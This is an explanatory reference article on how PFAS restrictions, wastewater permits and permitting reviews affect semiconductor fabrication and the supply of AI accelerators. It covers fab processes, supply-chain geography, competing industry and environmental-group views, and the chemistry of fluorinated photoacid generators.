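# Chemical and environmental rules on chip fabrication and their effect on the supply of AI compute

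## How AI chips are made and which environmental rules apply

Chip fabrication means making electronic circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. The factories that do this, called fabs, use long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, greenhouse gases, extremely pure water and large amounts of electricity. Governments regulate all of these, mostly under laws written to protect rivers, workers, consumers or the climate. Some fabs make the processors that train and run AI models, so a rule about wastewater or plastics can, in principle, change how much processing power ("compute") AI developers can buy, when they get it and where it comes from. Whether a rule does so depends on which inputs a fab cannot do without and which fabs make AI chips.

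### From bare wafer to packaged chip

The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *Background on Semiconductor Manufacturing and PFAS* (2023) describes a typical modern fab, with fans and filters at the top, then the clean room where tools work on the wafers, then a floor with thousands of pumps, and at the bottom the chillers, electrical gear and water systems. Automated vehicles carry boxes of up to 25 wafers from tool to tool through hundreds of steps. An advanced logic or memory fab cost roughly $20 billion when the paper came out.

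The consortium is an industry group whose members include Intel, Micron, TSMC and the toolmaker ASML. It compiled its papers to inform legislation on PFAS, a class of more than 10,000 fluorinated substances that break down extremely slowly or turn into other substances that do. Its description of how a fab works is detailed and useful, but it is an interested party when it judges what a fab cannot do without.

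For most of the process, the fab repeats the same four steps dozens of times: it prints a pattern, cuts it into the material below, adds a new layer, and washes the wafer.

Lithography prints the chip's design on the wafer. A tool coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, the photoresist, and exposes it to light using a mask that carries the design. A photoacid generator in the resist releases acid where the light strikes. The acid changes how easily the resist dissolves, so a developer fluid can wash part of it away and leave the pattern. PFAS are used at almost every step. They are in the photoacid generator, in anti-reflective coatings, in the topcoat that shields the resist from water in some tools, and in developers and rinses.

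*Modeling PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing to Quantify Trade-offs* (2025) counts each printing step that uses PFAS as one "PFAS-containing layer". For a 7-nanometre research design kit with nine levels of wiring, the layers in its table add up to 29, including 22 for the wiring but leaving out some masks for the transistors. The paper counts layers rather than kilograms because chipmakers and their chemical suppliers keep their recipes secret. Still, the trend in layers from one chip generation to the next resembles the trend in volumes estimated by the analysis firm TechInsights.

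The number of PFAS-containing layers in a chip depends partly on the light source used to print it. Older tools use deep ultraviolet light and need several passes, each with its own mask, to print the finest lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools can replace up to five of those masks with one, and in the same paper's model a 7-nanometre chip needs 18% fewer PFAS-containing layers with EUV than without it. An EUV tool draws about ten times as much power as its predecessor, although it also makes some other steps unnecessary. The number of masks rises again in generations finer than 7 nanometres, which AI processors use.

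Only about 0.8% of the PFAS used in lithography stays on the chip, according to the paper, and most of the rest goes into wastewater or an incinerator.

Etching cuts the printed pattern into the layer below. For precise work, the tool turns a fluorinated gas, such as carbon tetrafluoride, into a plasma, and fluorine from the gas carries silicon away as vapour. Many of these gases are strong greenhouse gases, and many also meet the broader definitions of PFAS, so the same gas can fall under both climate law and chemicals law.

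Deposition adds insulating films, metals and more silicon to the wafer. The films also build up on the chamber walls, which the fab cleans with more fluorinated gas. Some metal films are made from fluorinated compounds. The pumps and robots that serve the chamber need fluorinated lubricants, and many tools use fluorinated liquids to stay at an exact temperature.

Between steps, the fab washes the wafer with ultrapure water. According to the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, any gas or liquid that touches a wafer may contain impurities of no more than a few parts per billion, and in some cases a few parts per trillion. Ordinary pipes would shed particles or leach metal at that scale, so fabs use pipes, valves, seals and tanks made of fluoropolymers, which are plastic-like PFAS such as PTFE. Citing earlier research, *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026)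 reports that wafers with finer patterns take more water and chemicals, which puts AI processors among the industry's more demanding products.

All of this uses electricity, chiefly to run the tools and keep the clean room clean. A typical fab filters the clean room's entire volume of air every 30 to 60 seconds and replaces it with fresh air every four to seven minutes. The consortium counts fire, leaks and interruptions of critical services among the main threats to a running fab.

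In the last stage, packaging, manufacturers saw the wafer into separate chips, or dies, test them, and mount them in packages that connect them to a circuit board, carry off heat and keep out moisture. PFAS are used again here, in packaging materials and in the fluids that control temperature during tests. Solder sometimes contains lead, which product laws restrict.

### What an AI accelerator contains and where the parts come from

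An AI accelerator is a chip package built for AI work. It contains a processor made with one of the newest manufacturing processes ("leading-edge logic") and stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A step called advanced packaging joins them. Nvidia's B200, for instance, has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM.

An accelerator needs all of its parts to work, so the scarcest part, the binding constraint, limits how many can be made. If memory is the scarcest part, extra processors go into storage, and a rule that cuts processor production doesn't reduce the supply of accelerators until processors become the scarcest part.

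The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the vast majority of the world's most advanced logic chips, mostly in Taiwan. News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world’s chips* (2026) cites an April 2024 statement by the US Department of Commerce that TSMC made more than 90% of them. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts the share physically made in Taiwan at about 90%. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure includes older chips for cars and appliances, so it is a poor guide to AI chips.

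Arizona is the main exception to Taiwan's hold on advanced chipmaking. Handel Jones, head of the research firm International Business Strategies, gave the New York Times estimates that were republished in 三立新聞網's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026). TSMC's Arizona site can make about 30,000 wafers a month on a 4-nanometre process, while Taiwan makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month, some on processes two generations newer. Jones puts Arizona at 10 to 12% of TSMC's global supply, which is consistent with the Stimson figure.

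That share should grow, though slowly. In July 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first fab was ramping up production, equipment would start to arrive at the second in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027, and site preparation had begun for the fourth. The same month, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) put TSMC's planned American investment at $265 billion, for 12 fabrication and packaging facilities. In December, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company would invest $100 billion more.

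I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* reports a forecast that the research firm TrendForce made when the plan still stood at $165 billion. TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall from 71% in 2021 to 58% in 2030, and the American share to pass 20%. It probably counts more processes as "advanced" than the sources that give Taiwan 90%. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan's government has called a shift of 40% of capacity impossible, and according to 三立新聞網, its regulations keep overseas fabs at least one generation behind those at home. The newest processes will therefore stay in Taiwan for some time, whatever American permits allow.

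Two Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, together take more than four-fifths of HBM revenue. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports Counterpoint's figures for the second quarter of 2026, which give SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the sum exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung may have since overtaken SK hynix. The investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based its estimates on export statistics from the regions where the companies have their plants. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province, and SK hynix produces its HBM in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. Micron makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

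The supply chain for American-made AI chips still runs through Taiwan for advanced packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Nvidia Blackwell dies TSMC made in Arizona were still being shipped to Taiwan for packaging. Arizona's chips were still making the trip in December. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona and is working with outside firms in the meantime. Until those plants run, an American-made processor also depends on Taiwanese electricity, water and permits.

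Europe makes hardly any AI chips. TSMC's joint plant in Dresden, with NXP, Bosch and Infineon, is for automotive and industrial chips. But the Dutch company ASML makes the EUV tools. According to the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, one such machine has 100,000 parts, some of which contain PFAS, and its specialised components come from Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States. A European rule on fluoropolymer seals could in theory affect a fab in Taiwan through the machines it buys, even if the rule covered no European plant that makes AI chips.

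### Four kinds of rule

Chipmaking is subject to many loosely organized environmental rules. Sorting them by what each one regulates helps in assessing their effect on supply, because that determines which plants have to comply.

| What the rule acts on | Example | Plants it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Substances that firms may make or use | REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, under which the EU is preparing a restriction on PFAS | Plants in the EU, and plants elsewhere that buy chemicals, parts or tools from the EU |
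| Contents of products on sale | The EU's RoHS directive, which limits lead, cadmium and several other hazardous substances in electrical equipment | Plants anywhere whose chips go into equipment for the European market |
| Discharges and emissions from a site | Permits under the US Clean Water Act, which limit pollutants in a plant's wastewater | The site that holds the permit |
| Permission to build or connect a site | The US National Environmental Policy Act, which obliges federal agencies to study environmental effects before they fund or approve a project | New or expanding sites that need federal money or approval |

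Several of these rules can apply to one chemical over the course of its use, as with the photoacid generator used in lithography. A REACH restriction would determine whether a European fab may buy it. A limit on product contents would barely affect it, because little of lithography's PFAS stays on the chip. A discharge permit matters much more, because so much of the chemical leaves with the wastewater. An agency reviewing a proposed fab may also consider its expected wastewater before construction begins.

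The kinds of rule also affect different decisions. Review before construction can delay a new fab for months or years but does not affect fabs already running. Discharge limits usually lead fabs to install treatment equipment, which costs money and takes up space, though a limit that no available equipment can meet would stop production. A ban on a substance can threaten every plant in a jurisdiction at once, so legislators tend to attach long transition periods and exemptions (called derogations in EU law). Rules on product contents are the hardest to avoid by moving production, since they apply equally to imports.

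Secrecy particularly complicates the rules on substances. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which a third of the chemical products at the semiconductor workplaces surveyed contained at least one undisclosed ingredient. The consortium concedes that PFAS are difficult to trace through the parts of a manufacturing tool. Regulators who want to ban a substance, and fab managers who want to know whether the ban affects them, may not know which products contain it.

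All four examples are European or American, as is much of the public debate over such rules, but the plants that matter most for AI are in Taiwan and South Korea. Local regulators have primary authority over those plants' wastewater, building permits and grid connections. European and American laws affect them mainly through what they buy and where they sell.

### When an environmental rule becomes compute policy

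Compute governance is policy that deliberately acts on AI through the chips and data centres it needs. The best-known example is the export controls that the United States introduced in 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Subsidies for fabs can also count as compute governance when their purpose is to secure the supply of AI chips. Governments are drawn to compute as a point of control because accelerators are physical goods from very few suppliers, so officials can count them and block their sale far more easily than they can with data or algorithms.

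A wastewater permit has no such purpose. If it changes the supply of AI chips all the same, it works as a compute policy that nobody planned. Not every rule that costs a chipmaker money deserves that description, though, and some test is necessary to tell the cases apart. The one used throughout is this reference's own and comes from no statute or earlier study. A rule counts as unplanned compute policy if it meets all three conditions:

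1. It changes a decision to build or run a plant.
2. That plant matters for AI chips.
3. Other plants do not soon make up the lost output.

The condition about decisions is strict. Companies routinely warn regulators of closures and delays, and a warning in a consultation is evidence of what a company wants. Better evidence is a plant that opened late, shrank, closed or went to another country, together with some reason to think this would not have happened without the rule. Such a reason is often missing because a large project usually has several problems at once. For example, 三立新聞網 lists both permit reviews and strained labour relations among TSMC's difficulties in Arizona, so the project's troubles can't be attributed to either one alone.

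The map shows which plants matter for AI chips. A leading-edge fab in Taiwan and an HBM line in South Korea both matter, but the Dresden plant does not. A chemical plant or tool factory can matter as much as a fab if chipmakers have no other supplier for its product.

Replacement is usually the hardest condition to judge. If a rule shut TSMC's Arizona fab for three months, Jones's figures imply a loss of about 90,000 wafers, or roughly 2 to 3% of TSMC's advanced output for the year. Taiwanese fabs could cover much of that if they had slack. If they were full, the output would be lost, because new capacity takes years to build. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and Chen found the first fab still ramping up six years later. Shutting all of TSMC's advanced fabs in Taiwan for the same three months would remove 750,000 to 900,000 wafers, which nobody else could replace soon enough to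 matter. In either case, if HBM were the binding constraint that year, there would have been no memory for some of the lost wafers anyway.

An environmental rule also fails to qualify if it targets AI on purpose, because it is then a form of compute governance. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, propose mandatory life-cycle assessments before the release of AI models and before major expansions of infrastructure. Such a law would have environmental aims and might well slow the growth of compute, but it would be compute governance.

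Rules that affect chip supply can change how many accelerators are made, when they arrive, where they are made or what they cost, and arguments about the rules go wrong when people confuse these effects. If a rule changes the amount, fewer accelerators are made over some period, or more if a government relaxes the rule. If it changes the timing, the same accelerators arrive later. A twelve-month delay is a shortage for a company that needs them next year, but it may make little difference to supply over a decade.

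Relocation occurs when a chipmaker responds to a rule by building in another jurisdiction, so that local output falls by more than world output. Full relocation does not meet the replacement condition for the world as a whole, because the chips still get made. But it can matter a great deal to a government whose export controls or security plans depend on where the fabs are.

The most common effect of these rules is higher cost, which is also the easiest effect to overestimate. A fab that installs a better treatment plant may charge more per wafer, but the supply of compute doesn't change as long as buyers accept the price and the company builds what it planned. Higher costs reduce supply only when they are large enough to make a company cancel or shrink a fab, and for a $20 billion fab they would have to be very large.

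## Three views of what environmental rules do to chip supply

People disagree about whether environmental rules ever meet the three conditions for unplanned compute policy. The chip industry's trade associations argue that strict rules would stop or delay important plants and that their output would be lost. Environmental groups mostly deny that the rules meet the first condition, because they expect governments to relax a rule before it changes what a chipmaker does. On a third view, rules change where companies build and what they pay, but something else limits the number of AI chips.

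Trade associations write about chips in general, and environmental groups write about pollution. Most of the people involved don't write about AI compute specifically, so their arguments need some adapting before they apply to accelerators.

### The rules hold supply back

The European Semiconductor Industry Association (ESIA), which represents chipmakers in Europe, stated the boldest version of this view in *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS)* (2023), its September reply to an EU consultation on restricting PFAS. ESIA predicted that without a comprehensive exemption, Europe would very probably be unable to make chips, or even to import them, after the transition period. It had made the same prediction in the same words in June. It presumably mentioned imports because some PFAS stay in finished chips and their packages, so a ban on products containing PFAS would also cover chips from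 Taiwan or Korea.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), its American counterpart, and people who want faster permits for fabs also think that rules hold supply back. The combined case has five premises:

1. Fabs cannot do without PFAS. In ESIA's words, "most uses have no known PFAS alternatives".
2. Replacing PFAS takes too long. ESIA estimates that it generally takes 5 to 25 years to develop, test and introduce an alternative, and thinks that even a 12-year exemption may be too short.
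3. An exemption with gaps is little better than none, because a fab needs every one of its inputs.
4. Uncertainty and delay reduce investment. ESIA asks for "legal certainty", and advocates of permitting reform point out that a fab waiting for approval makes no chips.
5. Plants elsewhere cannot make up the loss soon enough.

The third premise is probably the strongest. The EU's proposal included a table of the industry's PFAS uses. ESIA called the table incomplete, sent back an expanded one, and would not rule out finding more uses later. If an exemption covered only listed uses, one omitted seal or lubricant could stop a production line that otherwise complied. This is a good reason to exempt the whole production chain, even if ESIA is too pessimistic about substitutes.

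The industry's long planning cycle lends some support to the second premise. According to ESIA, a new chip technology takes around ten years to go from basic research to mass production. If research on a process began on the first day of a 12-year exemption, the process would reach mass production with about two years left. A company would hesitate to build a fab around it without assurance that regulators would extend the exemption.

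ESIA's figures also suggest that exempting lithography would do little environmental harm. ESIA estimates from an SIA survey that European fabs use 2,248 kilograms of PFAS a year in lithography and release at most about half of it. But in its September reply, unlike its June one, ESIA also reported that fluorinated cooling fluids and refrigerants in European fabs released about 108 tonnes in 2022, roughly 90 times lithography's worst-case release. A regulator might well exempt photoresists and be much stricter about cooling fluids, although a fab needs both.

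Advocates of permitting reform argue that studies, permits and lawsuits delay construction, and that a late fab means lost output when demand is growing quickly. This argument doesn't depend on any claims about chemistry. TSMC's slow start in Arizona looks like an example of such a delay, though permit reviews were only one of the project's problems.

The warning about Europe has limited relevance to the world's supply of AI compute. ESIA puts the European industry at about 9% of the world market, and hardly any of its output is AI chips. If the EU blocked imports, European data centres would lose access to new accelerators, but manufacturers could sell them elsewhere. This would greatly change where compute is located but have little effect on the total amount. To reduce the world's supply, a European ban would have to affect something that fabs everywhere buy from Europe, such as ASML's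 lithography machines. ESIA asked for an exemption that covers manufacturing equipment, but its prediction was about chips made in Europe or shipped there.

ESIA gives the fifth premise the least support. The association complains that the restriction would put European chipmakers "at a competitive disadvantage" against those in places without similar rules. Those competitors can gain that advantage only if they keep making chips, and the more they make, the less the world's chip supply falls.

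The industry has an obvious interest in these rules, since its members would pay for the substitutes and bear the risk that they fail, and its language reflects that interest. ESIA wrote that without an adequate exemption the EU's ability to achieve its six political priorities, which include "Promoting our European Way of Life", would "simply collapse". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Chemical reaction* (2025) describes a lobbying campaign by PFAS producers and their customers that included meetings with policymakers, industry-funded research and hired consultancies. *The Disinformation Campaign*, by the journalists of the Forever Pollution Project, classifies the industry's arguments under headings that include "There is no alternative", "Shut down", "Relocation" and "Shortage". ESIA's reply contains at least the first three. These arguments can still be correct, and people with no stake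 in the industry also support the claim that fabs lack substitutes.

### The rules give way to chip demand

Environmental groups worry that chipmakers will get their exemptions and that PFAS production will grow as a result. Much of their recent evidence comes from ChemSec's *The world's top 10 PFAS producers* (September 2026). ChemSec, a Swedish non-profit that follows the market for hazardous chemicals, identified the ten largest producers and studied their investment plans, citing company documents for those plans in an annex.

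Eight of the ten companies are making multi-million-euro investments to increase production, according to CHEM Trust's summary of the results, *New report warns that the “AI revolution” could drive a new wave* (2026). The clearest exception is the German company BASF, which has committed to stop making PFAS by 2028. Archroma, a Swiss company, is switching to PFAS-free alternatives. ChemSec attributes the expansion to "three main sources of demand": AI and data-centre infrastructure, chip manufacturing, and materials for lithium-ion batteries (quoted in Corbett, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in “Forever Chemicals,” Research Finds*).

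*Věčné chemikálie mají nového zákazníka. Jmenuje se umělá inteligence* (Pavlovič, 2026) gives details from the annex. Japan's Daikin plans to triple its capacity for perfluoroelastomers, the rubber-like PFAS used in seals, by 2027 to supply chipmakers. (*Data centers are swapping water for forever chemicals to keep AI cool* [Hong, 2026] reports that Daikin will triple its overall PFAS capacity, but the narrower claim is more plausible.) France's Arkema has opened a unit in Kentucky that cost more than $60 million, and markets its output for uses including data-centre cooling. The American company Chemours is launching a new refrigerant for data centres. ChemSec estimates that half to two-thirds of Chemours's $5.8 billion revenue comes from PFAS.

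The view that rules give way can be set out in four premises:

1. AI increases the demand for PFAS, both in fabs and in data centres.
2. Producers are investing to meet that demand despite lawsuits and a pending European ban.
3. Governments consider chips strategically important, so they grant exemptions and speed up approvals.
4. The rules that remain are too weak to change what a fab makes.

ChemSec's own conclusion is about pollution. Its director, Anne-Sofie Bäckar, predicts "a new tidal wave of forever chemicals" unless governments insist on a rapid phase-out. The fourth premise turns this into a claim about chip supply, and ChemSec's figures provide little evidence for or against that premise.

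The third premise draws mostly on events in the United States. Food & Water Watch's *Toxic Mixture* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an order in July 2025 to reduce environmental regulation of data centres and fast-track their permits. Later that year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced plans to "get out of the way" of data centres, partly by speeding up its review of new chemicals for them. In July 2026, Hong reports, 17 environmental organisations wrote to the EPA to oppose a Chemours product for cooling data centres. *Environmental Groups Urge EPA To Reject New Pfas To Cool Datacenters* (Perkins, 2026) reports that the legal non-profit Earthjustice told the agency that approving the application as it stood would break the law. Clean Water Action, another American group, also holds this view. Environmental groups have also sued the EPA over chemicals for the chip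 industry.

These are real concessions to the AI industry, but many of them concern data-centre cooling, which is a poor guide to fabs. Data centres have a working alternative to PFAS in closed loops of water and glycol, which Pavlovič notes already make up most of the liquid-cooling market. He says no replacement exists yet for PFAS in the seals, tubes and membranes that resist a fab's etching chemicals. ChemSec's expert Jonatan Kleimark calls for avoiding hazardous chemicals where they aren't needed, and Evertiq's *AI-boomen driver upp efterfrågan på PFAS i elektronikindustrin* (2026) reports that the group wants the European restriction to cover data-centre cooling. The EU could do that without taking seals away from chipmakers.

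It is also unclear how much of the new PFAS will go to fabs. In the 2023 edition of its ranking, ChemSec complained that even shareholders don't know how much of each chemical their companies make and sell. Investment plans are a substitute for that missing data, but of the specific investments above, only Daikin's investment in perfluoroelastomers is clearly for chipmaking.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their prospects to investors. Solstice, an American producer on ChemSec's list, has called AI demand a generational opportunity. NRDC's *Chemours and Data Centers* quotes Chemours as expecting "robust growth in years ahead" from data centres, semiconductors and advanced electronics. Chemours plans to spend $20 million to $25 million a year on related research, less than half a percent of its revenue. A finished factory like Arkema's is better evidence than these statements.

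Even a finished factory doesn't prove that regulators have given way. A producer might expand because it expects exemptions, or it might expand where the strictest rules don't apply. Hong reports that Arkema is expanding in North America and Asia, which fits either explanation. Some producers are leaving the market. BASF has set an exit date, and 3M announced in 2022 that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025. Companies of that size would be unlikely to abandon a growing market if the rules and lawsuits had no force.

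Willson (2025), in *‘Forever chemicals’ industry aims to capitalize on AI boom*, describes a case that both camps can cite. Chemours wants to make more PFAS at two American plants with a long history of pollution, and gives demand for chips as its reason. An environmental group would say the company is using AI to excuse more pollution. A chipmaker would reply that it needs the material and that blocking the expansion could leave fabs short.

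The groups on this side also have policy positions to promote. ChemSec is partly funded by the Swedish government and advocates stricter regulation, according to The Next Web (2024). In its *submission to public consultation*, ChemSec told the EU that it "strongly supports a broad group restriction" of PFAS. CHEM Trust supports the EU's proposal and wants Britain to copy it. Linking PFAS to AI gets these groups attention in a year when data centres are unpopular. That gives them a reason to present fabs and cooling together, but it doesn't make their count of expanding producers wrong.

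### The rules move plants and add cost

No economist, chip analyst or compute researcher seems to have argued the third view in full. Its parts come from people who were making other points, including some who would dislike the conclusion. It has four premises:

1. The scarcest part of an accelerator sets the number that manufacturers can make.
2. The scarcest part usually comes from plants that the strictest environmental rules don't reach.
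3. When a rule makes one place unattractive, companies build in another.
4. AI chips are valuable enough for chipmakers to absorb the cost of complying or pass it on.

The first premise is close to arithmetic. Suppose manufacturers have enough memory for 100 accelerators and enough processors for 120. If a rule cuts processor output by 10%, 108 processors remain and manufacturers can still build 100 accelerators. Accelerator production falls only if the cut leaves fewer than 100 processors. A 25% cut, for example, leaves 90, so manufacturers build ten fewer accelerators.

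The second premise is that the plants that matter most for AI are in Taiwan and South Korea, where European and American rules do not directly apply. But Taiwan and South Korea have their own rules about water, power and land, and a serious restriction there would affect those plants. The premise therefore applies only to the best-known rules, not to environmental rules in general.

The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from the industry. ESIA's complaint about competitors abroad implies that production would shift to them, and the Forever Pollution Project lists relocation among the stock arguments. By the standard set earlier for warnings, this is weak evidence, because a company that threatens to leave may stay. Relocation is also slow, as TSMC's experience in Arizona shows. If a rule stopped production on the newest processes in Taiwan, no other place would be ready to take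 over.

The fourth premise looks sound for most inputs. Arkema's Kentucky unit cost about 0.3% as much as a $20 billion fab. ChemSec values the world PFAS market at around €26 billion a year, Pavlovič reports, which is a small fraction of what TSMC alone plans to invest in the United States. If PFAS became scarce or expensive, chipmakers could outbid almost anyone else who wanted them. But the premise fails for rules that ban an input, because a fab can't buy a material that no one may legally sell it.

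Timing also matters, because the scarcest part changes over the years and a fab takes several years to build. If a company fails to get a permit for a processor fab in 2026, accelerator output might be unaffected in 2027, when memory is the scarcest part, but much lower in 2031, when processors are. Someone who looks only at the present shortage will underestimate the effect of rules on new plants.

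No organised group has a stake in the third view as a whole, though several could use parts of it. A government that wants to attract fabs can cite relocation as a reason for lighter rules, and a regulator can cite it to reassure the public that the world won't run out of chips.

### Where the views part

The first two views conflict less than their language suggests, and both could be right. ESIA predicts what would happen if chipmakers got no broad exemption, while environmental groups fear that they will get one. The EU's committee for socio-economic analysis has recommended exemptions of up to 12 years for semiconductors, so the practical argument is now about what the exemptions cover and what happens when they end.

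Four disputed points decide which view is closest to the truth:

1. Whether chipmakers can replace PFAS. ESIA says that most uses have no known alternative and that some may never have one. CHEM Trust says that innovative companies are already creating PFAS-free alternatives for the semiconductor sector. The third view can do without an answer for as long as the fabs that matter most for AI may go on using PFAS.
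2. How much force the rules keep after exemptions. The industry expects gaps and expiry dates to cause trouble even under a generous exemption, while environmental groups expect governments to fill the gaps and extend the dates. On the third view, what remains is mainly a cost.
3. Whether water, power and permits delay plants that matter for AI. Advocates of permitting reform say that they do, and critics of American policy reply that the government is already clearing the way. These rules are local, so the answer could differ between Arizona, Taiwan and South Korea.
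4. Whether other plants replace lost output. The first view needs the answer to be no, at least for several years, and the third needs it to be yes, unless some other part is the scarcest anyway. The second view hardly depends on it, since its holders don't expect much output to be lost. The answer probably depends on the product: many companies can make an ordinary chip, but very few can make a leading-edge processor, a stack of high-bandwidth memory or an EUV machine.

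## Whether chipmakers can do without PFAS

Fabs use PFAS for many purposes, and some PFAS are much easier to replace than others. Suppliers already offer PFAS-free photoresists, although in 2023 the industry expected to need more than 25 years to replace a key ingredient. But nobody has found a substitute for the fluorinated gases that etch silicon. A fab needs all of its inputs, so PFAS-free photoresists reduce its PFAS use but don't allow it to run under a complete ban.

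### Why the carbon–fluorine bond is useful

PFAS are both useful and persistent because the bond between carbon and fluorine is very strong. *PFAS Workshop* (2023), a set of slides that the trade associations ESIA and SEMI prepared for a meeting with the European Commission, gives the energy needed to break it as 503 kilojoules per mole, compared with 376 for a carbon-carbon bond and 305 for a carbon-nitrogen bond. Fluoropolymers therefore withstand hot acids and plasmas that would destroy an ordinary plastic, as well as the natural processes that break down most waste.

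Fluorine atoms are also small and attract electrons strongly. *Review of essential use of fluorochemicals in lithographic patterning and semiconductor processing* (Ober, Käfer and Deng, 2022) traces several other properties to this. Fluorine makes a nearby acid group much stronger. Fluorinated films repel both water and oil, bend light less than almost any other solid, and insulate well. Many uses need several of these properties at once, which makes PFAS hard to replace. Silicones, for instance, repel water nearly as well as PFAS, but they soften at low temperatures and resist the oxygen plasma that fabs use to strip coatings.

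Researchers at Cornell University wrote the review, but a group of companies called the Semiconductor PAG Consortium commissioned and funded it. Fully independent assessments are scarce. One reason, according to *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, is that the data on how well resists work are in manufacturers' internal reports rather than in journals.

### The industry's estimates

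*The Impact of a Potential PFAS Restriction on the Semiconductor Sector* (Tyrwhitt Jones, 2023) gives the fullest set of estimates of how long it would take to replace PFAS in chipmaking. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium hired Tyrwhitt Jones's employer, the consultancy RINA, to compile what its members reported. Those members accounted for 69% of the world's capital spending on chipmaking and 70% of equipment sales in 2021. The study is therefore a good guide to what fabs use, but its replacement times are forecasts by companies that would have to pay for the changes.

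Tyrwhitt Jones estimates that a fab needs three to four years to introduce a substitute that already exists and works in its present equipment. The estimate is three to more than ten years if the equipment has to change, and five to more than 25 years if chemists still have to invent the substitute, with no guarantee that they will succeed.

| Use | What the PFAS do | Candidate substitutes | Consortium's estimate |
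|---|---|---|---|
| Photoacid generators | Release a strong acid where light strikes the resist | Fluorine-free acids; metal-oxide resists | More than 25 years |
| Most other lithography materials, including surfactants | Spread films evenly, repel water, reduce reflections | Hydrocarbon or silicone surfactants; fluorine-free coatings | 15 to more than 20 years |
| Etching gases | Cut precise, straight-sided features | None known | No date; the industry would have to replace silicon itself |
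| Chamber-cleaning gases | Remove deposits from the walls of tools | Nitrogen trifluoride; fluorine gas | Partly replaced already |
| Heat-transfer fluids | Hold tools, and chips under test, at an exact temperature | Water and glycol in a few tools | 8 to more than 14 years where a substitute exists |
| Pump oils and lubricants | Lubricate without giving off gas or particles | Silicone oil, with worse performance | More than 10 years; more than 25 in lithography |
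| Fluoropolymer pipes, valves and seals | Carry corrosive chemicals without contaminating them | None for many parts | More than 15 years |
| Packaging materials | Insulate, keep out moisture, relieve stress | PFAS-free insulating polymers | More than 5 years for fluxes; 20 or more for most adhesives |

These figures apply only if a fab changes one material at a time. Tyrwhitt Jones warns that replacing all PFAS could take much longer, partly because there are too few specialists to replace them all at once.

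Fabs have good reason to be cautious about new materials, because small losses add up over the 2,000 or more steps in making a leading-edge chip. If a new resist spoiled 0.2% of chips at each layer instead of 0.1%, a fab would make about 3% fewer good chips over the 29 PFAS-containing layers of the 7-nanometre design described earlier. It would need more tools, water and power to make up the difference.

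### How fluorine makes a photoacid strong and keeps it in place

Among the PFAS uses with an estimated replacement date, photoacid generators are expected to take the longest, and chemists have studied them closely. Most consist of two electrically charged parts. Light breaks up the positive part and frees a proton, which joins the negative part to form an acid. The fab then bakes the wafer, and the acid cuts protecting groups off the resist's polymer so that the developer can dissolve it. The reaction doesn't use up the acid, so the same acid can cut more groups. This process, called chemical amplification, lets a little light cause a large chemical change.

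The acid has to be extremely strong because the polymer gains weakly acidic groups as it reacts, and these dampen the reaction. Chemists measure an acid's strength by its pKa, a logarithmic scale on which lower numbers mean stronger acids. Ober and colleagues give methanesulfonic acid a pKa of −2, which is already strong. Replacing the three hydrogen atoms on its carbon with fluorine lowers the pKa to −14, a trillionfold increase in the acid's tendency to give up its proton. The fluorine draws electrons away from the acid group, which then holds the proton only loosely.

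Acid also spreads through the resist during the bake. If it travels too far, it dissolves material that should have stayed, and the edges of the pattern blur. The acid with a pKa of −14 is a small molecule that spreads easily and partly evaporates, so it works poorly for very fine patterns. Larger molecules move less, which is probably one reason suppliers originally chose long fluorinated chains.

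The bulk doesn't have to come from fluorine, though. Fluorine's effect on acid strength fades after two or three carbon atoms, so the rest of the molecule can be something else. Ober and colleagues describe generators that attach a short fluorinated segment to a sugar, and others that fix the acid to the resist polymer. *Recent advances in polymeric chemically amplified positive resists* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports features as small as 37.5 nanometres printed with EUV light using a polymer-bound generator. Such resists are harder to make, and an acid that can barely move may not reach enough of the polymer.

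Shortening the chain may not satisfy a regulator. *Practical Guidance on Selecting Analytical Methods for PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing Wastewater* gives the consortium's working definition of PFAS as any chemical that contains a carbon atom with two or three fluorine atoms attached. A generator with one such carbon is still a PFAS, so it would fall under a broad ban even if a chemist had removed most of its fluorine.

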